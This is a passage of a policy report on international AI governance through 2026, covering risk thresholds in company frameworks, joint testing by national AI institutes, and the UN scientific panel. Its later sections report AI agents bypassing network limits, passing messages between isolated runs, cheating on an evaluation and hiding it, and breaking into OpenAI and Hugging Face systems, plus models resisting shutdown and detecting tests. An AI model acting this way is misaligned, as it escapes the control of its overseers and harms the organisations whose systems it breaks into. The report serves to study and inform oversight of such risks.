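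The only summit texts that both the US and China have endorsed left out thresholds. Four texts are too few to prove that thresholds were the obstacle, and the Paris statement failed to win both endorsements even though it left them out too. Still, a host who wants many signatures has good reason to avoid the subject.

Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, has offered two explanations for the lack of progress. Its *Do AI summits work?* (2026) blamed the size of the New Delhi summit and argued that smaller expert or regional meetings would produce solutions that larger ones could later adopt. A month later, Chatham House argued more pessimistically that the US has no incentive to restrict its companies by international agreement when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the trained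 parameters) and training processes.

A smaller meeting would solve the first problem but not the second. But checking a threshold does not always require access to a model's weights. The Seoul ministers wanted to identify dangerous capabilities, and testers can measure many of those by giving a model questions and tasks. Chinese developers who release their weights openly have already given outsiders what they would need. The harder cases are models that a company keeps private or has not finished training.

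### Company thresholds in 2026

Because governments have not agreed on shared thresholds, companies still decide under their own frameworks when a model is too dangerous to release as it is. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI reserves this level for capabilities that create "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm" and requires safeguards for such a model even during development.

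OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the announcement, even though the model had crossed the highest threshold in the company's framework. The company limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The release is consistent with the Seoul commitments, which allow release when a company judges the remaining risk tolerable. But OpenAI set the threshold, chose the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient.

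Other companies set different thresholds for cyberattacks. G42's framework calls for strict measures once a model "could facilitate cybersecurity threats", which probably describes any model that is good at programming. A regulator who applied G42's wording to OpenAI's models would have acted years before Astra.

The differences are easier to see for chemical and biological weapons, which nearly all the frameworks cover. The table gives the main conditions in five of the frameworks, as METR quoted them in December 2025.

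| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What help counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic, lower of two levels | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain weapons and deploy them |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with no generative AI |
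| Microsoft, "High" | Medium-skilled people, or experts | Meaningful help with a known threat for the first group, or a novel one for the second |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory experience of biology | Help to develop a biological weapon |

A model that helps a novice make a known biological agent but offers no useful help in spreading it would reach OpenAI's "High" level. It might stay below Anthropic's lower level, which covers both making a weapon and deploying it. Whether it reached Google DeepMind's level would depend partly on how many people might try. Uplift also depends on what the model is compared with, since a model only slightly better than its rivals can still give a great deal of uplift over the tools of 2021.

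Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 but kept two levels for these weapons. In the version that METR quoted, the higher level covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes that already have expert teams. In the rewritten policy, the higher level, CB-2, concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows how much judgement it takes to decide whether a model has crossed a level. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

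The same rewrite removed Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy took effect on 24 February, three days after governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. It is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul, where the companies agreed to stop in the extreme case, with no exception for competition.

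A serious argument for the change is that if one company pauses alone, the others carry on, and the most advanced model may end up with a less careful developer. This argument also supports a shared threshold, because a company would lose much less by stopping if its competitors had to stop at the same point. Meanwhile, Anthropic keeps changing its policy. METR's *Published company policies* shows that by November 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, the fifth version that year. An official who wants to hold Anthropic to its thresholds first has to work out which version applied when the company released a given model.

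### The International AI Safety Report

Any government that returned to the Seoul promise would need an agreed account of what AI can do. The summits already have one. It began at Bletchley, where the UK government announced that it had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing of a report on the science of frontier AI. An interim version was ready for Seoul and the first full edition for Paris. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

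More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Researchers write the chapters and have the final say over the text. An Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, comments on the drafts. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's method is faster and gives no single government a veto, but a government that dislikes a finding can ignore it because it never agreed to it.

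The International AI Safety Report proposes no threshold, because its task is to summarise the science without recommending policy. It describes the companies' safety frameworks and notes that most such efforts remain voluntary. Its findings on testing matter more for anyone who wants to set a threshold. Tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and some exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability can go undetected.

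This would undermine a threshold that applies only when a test proves a capability. In 2025 several companies avoided the problem by treating an uncertain result as if the threshold had been crossed. They added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Participants at Bletchley had discussed a stronger form of this rule, in which models would be presumed dangerous until proven safe. It protects people better when the tests are poor, but it places expensive restrictions on some harmless models. Companies will accept those restrictions more readily if their competitors face the same rule.

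The paper also describes a dilemma about timing. Governments that act on thin evidence may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for better evidence may act too late. The ministers in Seoul acknowledged both sides, wanting both more data on some risks and "proactive measures" on dangerous capabilities. Provisional thresholds with a fixed review date would have been one way to do both, but the ministers never proposed any.

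### The next summit

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and it will compete with more forums than Bletchley did. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in mid-2026 in which AI executives joined the G7 leaders at Évian, all 193 UN member states held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and China prepared its own World AI Conference. Ministers have limited time for such meetings, and a country that dislikes the agenda of one can put its effort into another.

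The Swiss hosts could still take up the Seoul text. The 27 countries that signed it in 2024 already include the United States, Britain, France, South Korea and the Emirates, where many of the leading developers are based, so the hosts would not need 91 endorsements. They would have to add cyberattacks to the ministers' list of dangerous capabilities and set a new deadline. They would also have to choose between starting without China and looking for wording that China would sign.

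## The network of national AI safety institutes

If the Geneva summit revives the Seoul promise, governments will also have to agree on how to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two institutes can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions because their scores differ. In autumn 2024, three national AI institutes gave one model the same reading test, and the model scored 73.3% in Britain, 77.5% in Singapore and 82.7% in the United States. If their governments had agreed on a threshold of 80%, only the US institute would have reported that the model had crossed it.

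Institutes could disagree in the same way about a more dangerous ability than reading comprehension, such as carrying out a cyberattack. The three institutes belong to an international network of government testers that spends most of its time on such problems.

### Who belongs

The Network grew out of the statement of intent on safety science from the Seoul summit. The US Departments of Commerce and State launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the *FACT SHEET* from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, members announced a joint mission statement, a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound).

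The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. China and India are not members, although India hosted the 2026 summit. The institutes can download and test Chinese models whose weights are public, but the Chinese government does not help choose the testing methods and has little reason to accept the results.

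Members' budgets differ widely. The American centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to AP (2026).

Even with that money, UK AISI needs others' permission to see unreleased models. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. Anthropic had also not shared the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute, and did not explain why. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would get access to models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When a reporter asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about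 the permanence of any outcome".

The EU is in a stronger legal position because the European Commission, whose AI Office is the EU's member of the network, can fine developers under the AI Act. These differences would matter for a shared threshold even if every institute used identical tests, because an institute without access to a model can't determine whether the model has crossed the threshold.

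### Three institutes and one model

The reading test was part of the Network's first joint exercise, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that two of the three tests were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. Easy tests were still adequate for the exercise, because the institutes wanted to learn how to test models together.

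On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. Yet Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, against 94.8% in Britain and 96.4% in the United States. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together and found two causes. Their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and they allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. A model can solve a problem and still get no credit if it runs out of space before stating the answer. With both issues fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Britain's remained 1.6 points below the American one, somewhat more than the stated margins of error (0.6 and 0.5 points) would explain.

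The institutes disagreed on the reading scores because they had prompted the model differently. Nobody had made a mistake, so debugging could not settle the disagreement. The test, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Britain and Singapore both gave basic instructions, but Singapore added four examples and Britain gave none. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and their score was almost ten points above Britain's. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one to what a determined user would get. The determined user's result matters more for a dangerous capability, since someone planning an attack will put some effort into the prompt. An agreement between governments on a test score therefore means little unless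 they also agree on how hard the tester should try.

The Americans ran a third test, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, which have less text to learn from. But the Americans had supplied worked examples only in English, which may have caused some of the gap. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

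### Safety rules in other languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which studied how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A safeguard that works in English is of limited use if a person can get around it by asking in Swahili. The results came out at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025.

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States, which has most of the leading developers, is the only member not listed, and it is also absent from the list for the third exercise. It therefore seems not to have taken part in two of the Network's three joint tests.

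### Testing agents

Members published the third exercise in July 2025, when they met in Vancouver. It dealt with AI agents, which are harder to test than chatbots because agents take many steps and use software tools. An agent may do something unsafe partway through and still finish with a harmless result, so testers have to examine each step as well as the outcome.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Participants tested two models as agents, in nine languages, on about 1,500 tasks with about 1,200 tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, in their best languages, one agent behaved safely in about 57% of cases and the other in about 35%. The best rates in the earlier exercise, which used conversations, were around 99%. The models and topics also differed, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.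 English had a small advantage overall, but it disappeared or reversed for some tasks.

Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people then checked the grades. These model judges disagreed with the human graders about 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages the judges were too lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. If one institute relied on such a judge and another paid people to read the transcripts, the first would tend to rate the same agent as safer. Human graders are slow and expensive, though, so an institute that wants to test every new model in nine languages will be tempted to do without them.

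UK AISI led the work on cyberattacks. The British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models on Cybench and Intercode, two public collections of hacking tasks. They started with ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied one setting at a time. More randomness in the output made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit to five million produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI cautions that this may not hold for more capable models, which could make better use of the extra tokens. The agents of 2026 are far more capable than the models of mid-2025, so a tester who kept the old limit could easily underestimate them.

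Faults in the test computers turned up in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores. A tester who didn't read the transcripts could therefore underestimate a model's hacking ability, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

UK AISI's account of the third exercise doesn't name the models, so the results reveal little about any particular product. Leaving out the names probably made it easier for governments to cooperate, since none had to embarrass a company, but it also means that nobody could use the results to decide whether to release a model. None of the three exercises set out to measure how much models help with chemical or biological weapons, the first capability that ministers named in Seoul.

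### Dropping the word "safety"

In December 2025 members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the UK government presented the renaming as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The trade publication MLex instead emphasized the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

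People who see a retreat can cite changes made by the US government. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. In 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports. The Network's own work offers some support for this view. In San Francisco, members issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, but by early 2026 they listed whether evaluations should use a model of risk at all as an open question.

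Others see a narrower task that all ten members can accept, which is to improve tests of AI systems. Better tests are useful both to an American administration that dislikes regulation and to a European Commission that enforces it. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the Network "one of the most tangible policy innovations" of the AI summits. She wants to link its institutes to the UN's scientific panel on AI (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*).

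The second reading fits the record better, because all the joint exercises before the change were about test methods and members continued that work afterwards. But what they dropped matters for thresholds. Participants in the OECD's Paris session noted that governments that agree on a score still need a model of how harm happens to decide which score is too high.

### The American centre

NIST described the United States' part in the Network in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026). It wrote that the centre takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. The word "safety" does not appear in the announcement, although it was in the names of both the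 centre and the Network when the Network began.

This is franker than most official accounts of scientific cooperation. Every government in the Network presumably has interests to defend, and the UK government mentioned new jobs and public trust when it announced the new name. But the Network will be hard to open to China because a founding member takes part to counter authoritarian influence, and other countries may wonder whether a test method reflects good science or American preferences. Here the two seem to overlap, since the published principles are mostly good practice for any laboratory.

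The Commerce Department hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement left after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has called for more funding for the centre.

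The centre's name changed again that autumn. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" while keeping the existing legal definition, according to Space.com's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

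The administration also plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report to a White House office informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think the centre would gain influence and perhaps a bigger budget. Because the centre no longer publishes its findings, outsiders would have trouble telling which outcome had occurred, and other institutes can't try to reproduce the results.

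### What members agreed in February 2026

In February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, the members set out eight principles, including transparency, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Americans had helped to write the principles, several of which respond directly to problems from the joint exercises.

Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they build or run a test. They should publish their methods and choices in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and report each evaluation separately. They should look for faults in their results, for instance by reading transcripts, and estimate their uncertainty. Test conditions should resemble real use and account for different languages and cultures. The main findings should be clear to non-specialists, such as the officials who might act on them.

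In the principle most relevant to the 2024 reading test, members agreed that testers may measure either a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use, depending on the purpose of the test, and should adjust the prompts and settings to match. Two institutes that followed this principle could still get scores ten points apart, but their reports would show why.

The five open questions are harder. Besides the use of risk models, members had not settled which measurements to put first when money and time are short, how flexible a standard report template should be, or how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone. They were also unsure how much to publish. A detailed account of how a tester got a model to help with a cyberattack lets other institutes check the result, but it could also help an attacker.

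The agreement, which NIST called a "preliminary consensus", contains no threshold. Members could follow it without changing a law or confronting a company, which helps explain why ten governments agreed on it within about two months of the San Diego meeting.

### The best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*. *Best Practice* is for independent evaluators who run automated tests, in which software grades the answers. It builds on draft guidance from NIST and assumes that evaluators will use tests others have already written.

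An evaluator who wants to know how well a model finds security flaws in software first writes down the purpose of the test, such as comparing products for a customer or judging the risk of misuse. The evaluator then defines the ability exactly, including what the test will leave out. If the ability has separate parts, such as spotting a flaw and exploiting it, each needs its own score.

Next, the evaluator should choose a test by surveying the public ones, reading some of the questions and noting what each test really measures. A test is no use for comparing the leading models if they all score near the top. A model may also have seen the questions during training, which would inflate its score, so tests with private questions or answers are safer. Results from human experts also help, because they show whether a score of 10% is strong or weak.

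The evaluator fixes the procedure before running the test and must grade every model the same way. The prompts can differ between models if the aim is to find the best each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look worse than it is. The evaluator also has to record whether the model's safeguards were on or off, which would matter under the Seoul ministers' approach of judging risk without safeguards.

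Next the evaluator adjusts prompts and settings to bring out the model's ability, a process called elicitation. Evaluators can easily inflate the score by accident if they tune a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score, because the prompt will fit those questions unusually well. The members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. They recommend splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, the evaluator might use four to experiment with, 146 to tune on and 50 for the final score.

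The evaluator then starts with small runs to catch errors before paying for a full one. It should run each question several times, because a model's answers vary. If another model does the grading, people should check a sample of its grades, as they did in the joint test of agents. The evaluator keeps complete logs and records the model's version, its settings and the company that hosted it, since the same model can perform differently on different hosts.

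Results should come with a measure of uncertainty. If the model gets 40 of the 50 final questions right, its score is 80%. Treating the questions as a random sample, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. The usual 95% range is about twice that on either side, from 69% to 91%, which is too wide to settle whether the model has crossed a threshold of, say, 75%. With 1,000 final questions and the same score, the range would shrink to roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. The members describe their percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a large supply of questions could keep more of them for the final score.

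That range accounts only for chance in which questions were asked. Other problems can also affect a score, but no formula converts them into a margin of error. A model may score well by finding the answers online or in files left in the test environment. It may also detect that it is being tested, a problem that the International AI Safety Report had raised, and the members warn that the transcript may contain no mention of this. Evaluators can cut off internet access and search the transcripts for cheating or for remarks about being tested. They can also compare their scores with the developer's own, in case a faulty set-up has made the model perform badly.

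### What the guidance leaves out

*Best Practice* sets no threshold either, and the members put the interpretation of results outside its scope. They also left out tests of agents, studies of human uplift, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Those are the evaluations a government would need most for the dangers on the Seoul list. Uplift studies examine whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, and tests of a model's tendencies examine whether it tries to evade oversight.

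Beginning with automated tests was still reasonable, because new evaluators usually run them first and much of the advice on logs and hidden faults also applies to harder tests. The advice may also gain some legal weight. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires valid, reproducible evaluations, as the members note, so the Commission could use the Network's methods as a benchmark when it examines a company's tests.

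Three members have since published answers to some of the open questions, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic environments. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons and successful ways around safeguards.

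The French paper comes closest to discussing thresholds. It advises evaluators with limited resources to first work out what decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. A government that had answered these three questions in advance would have most of a threshold, as well as its trigger. But this is one institute's advice on using scarce time well, and the other members have not adopted it as a rule.

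The Network's first guidance document appeared in July 2026, twenty months after the Network's launch, and covers the kind of test members considered easiest to start with. Members plan to write further guidance, with particular attention to agents. Also in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills.

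## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In September 2026, a UN panel of 40 scientists and other experts published an assessment of the break-in at Hugging Face, which had happened about ten weeks earlier. The panel also presents an annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN created both the panel and the Dialogue in 2025. Neither can set thresholds or give companies orders, but the Dialogue is open to all 193 UN member states, unlike the other forums.

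### From autonomous weapons to a digital compact

UN discussions of AI began with weapons, according to Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, which supports the UN's work. She told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that in 2013 an investigator for the UN's Human Rights Council raised the question of machines that choose whom to kill, and that diplomats in Geneva took it up in arms control talks a year later. Other parts of the UN dealt separately with privacy, bias and ethics until the Secretary-General, António Guterres, tried to bring the work together.

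In September 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI called for a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). France and Canada had wanted the same model for what became the Global Partnership on AI. The advisory body's proposal was already in the draft of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that governments adopted the same month.

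Safety was contentious in those negotiations. Dwan, who worked on them, recalls developing countries asking whether safety was "a way to prevent access" to a powerful technology. Some feared another Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and asks all others to forgo them. She thinks governments have since come to agree more on the need to discuss safety. But a shared risk threshold could easily revive the suspicion, because a country without frontier models might see it as a rule that protects the lead of countries that have them.

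After several more months of talks in New York, described in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set out how the panel and the Dialogue would work. It did so without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's record. Governments did not split publicly until the Assembly later appointed the panel's members.

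### What the panel may and may not do

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must continue to do so.

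More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first panel. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. Eight members come from Africa, but Kenya is the only African country in the network of AI institutes. Members do not represent their governments, and a panel that includes Russian, Iranian and Israeli members would be hard to arrange if they did.

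The Assembly requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe what is known about a danger but can't tell governments where to set a threshold. The panel analyses existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to inspect a company's models or records. It must also leave out military AI. That exclusion is hard to apply to cyberattacks, because a model that finds flaws in a hospital's network can also find them in an army's.

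Funding could threaten the panel's independence. The resolution provides for a secretariat within the UN's existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions, including from the private sector. An AI company could therefore help pay for a body that assesses the risks of its products. The Assembly did ask for contributions to be public, so outsiders could see such payments.

### The first report

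The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened. Governments did not have to approve the text. Panel members broadly agreed with it but did not have to endorse every point.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds, but that no standardised evaluation or outside verification supports those thresholds. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

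There are few such companies. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Governments elsewhere that object to a company's threshold can restrict its product in their own countries, but they have little say over what the company trains.

Much of the report's material on testing, such as models recognising tests, had already appeared in the International AI Safety Report. The panel gave more attention to countries that don't build frontier models. It noted that models are less safe in languages with little training data, which the AI institutes had also studied, and that safeguards may not fit the way people misuse AI locally. For example, a model could pass a fraud test written in English about bank transfers and still be very useful to a fraudster in East Africa who uses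 mobile money and a local language.

The panel saw no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and it cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Its members also want explicit criteria for when an agent must defer to a person. These criteria would act as thresholds while the agent is working, whereas the thresholds in company frameworks mostly apply before release.

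Some of the report's language comes close to the limit on giving advice. The panel wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and listed what liability and incident-reporting rules need to cover. It is hard to describe a serious danger without implying that someone should act, but a government wanting to dismiss the report could complain about such passages. The report also shows signs of haste. Its summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, while a later chapter gives the earlier year as 1940 and limits the finding to the United States.

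An annual report will also go out of date quickly. The panel recorded that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Assembly had anticipated this by allowing shorter thematic briefs between reports. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

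### The brief on losing control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* page summarises what agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests did between May and July without a human directing the individual steps. The agents bypassed limits on their network access and passed messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They also cheated in an evaluation, tried to conceal the cheating, and broke into some systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

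The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's agents did not reach that point permanently, because people stopped them. The panel argues that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

The reasoning depends on the brief's distinction between two kinds of failure, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and a more competent system will make fewer such mistakes. A system may also competently pursue a goal that conflicts with what its users want, which researchers call misalignment, and greater competence makes this problem worse. At OpenAI, the agents' goal was to cheat on the evaluation, and they escaped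 to the internet as a step towards it.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. These are the closest the panel's account comes to warning signs, though the panel sets no level for any of them and recommends no threshold.

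The conditions are still useful for judging the thresholds that companies and governments already use. A capability threshold covers only the second condition, so a regulator who relied on a hacking score alone would treat two equally skilled models the same, even if one had repeatedly tried to deceive its testers. An inspector could check the third condition by examining how a developer isolates its test networks and protects its passwords, and both defences failed in this case. The first is the hardest to test, because a model that conceals its actions may also behave well when it detects an evaluation.

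The panel's more obvious interpretation of the incident is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious one is that current training methods may lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Governments could require a secure test environment for any model above a certain hacking ability and expect that to work fairly well if poor security was the only cause, but better isolation would mostly delay the problem if training methods are also to blame.

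The evidence does not show how concerned to be. The panel drew on disclosures by the two companies, METR's independent investigation and wider research, so it partly depended on what OpenAI chose to reveal. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. That seems right, since nobody has run agents this capable for long enough to know.

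The panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and made no recommendations. Its strongest argument for international action is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. A developer that saw one agent pass messages between separate runs might dismiss it as a bug, but would probably take it more seriously if four competitors had seen the same thing. This makes a good case for comparable incident reports, such as those the OECD has proposed. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term diplomats normally use for joint responses to threats to peace.

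### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its four themes were AI opportunities and implications, bridging AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights (UN, 2026). UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired it.

More than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. But at an event described in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 from more than 170. The organisers may have counted registrations in one case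 and attendance in another. By any of these counts, far more countries took part than have signed up to the G7's process or joined the OECD's partnership.

The UN consulted for six months before the Global Dialogue and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. This may make it hard to set thresholds through the UN, because governments would have to agree to them.

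The meeting did not produce a negotiated text. Under the resolution, the co-chairs write a summary on their own responsibility, so they can publish it without settling every dispute over wording. No government has committed to anything in it.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists four areas where the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks. Closing the divides in computing power, data and skills requires sustained investment. Developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system. Finally, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

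Safety had its own theme in Geneva but is not one of the four areas. It appears only in the general reference to risks and in the passage on children. Dangerous capabilities and thresholds do not appear in the four areas, even though the panel presented its findings on company thresholds on the first day.

The co-chairs support "inclusive and interoperable approaches" to common standards and more coherence among existing initiatives. Interoperable rules can work together without being the same. The EU and California, for instance, could keep their different compute thresholds and still accept the same test report from a developer whose model exceeds both. That would save developers work and help officials compare models, but it would not set a shared threshold for action.

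The next Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, has a more demanding task. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Supporters of thresholds therefore have less than a year to get thresholds included in the priority areas.

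### The argument over a universal forum

The first argument for including every country is that everyone who bears the risks of AI should have a say in the rules. At the opening, the ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies, argued that countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the rules, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. The scientific panel cites a UN count of 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The argument is strong for a risk threshold, because people in Senegal would live with the chosen level of risk as much as people in California. Including every country early would also make it harder for a developer to avoid a threshold by moving its training abroad.

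But many governments want other things from the UN. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organisation of developing countries, calls for financing, capacity-building and measurable progress. Those requests are reasonable, and a ministry with no engineers to read a test report would have little use for a threshold. However, the requests compete with safety for two days of ministers' time.

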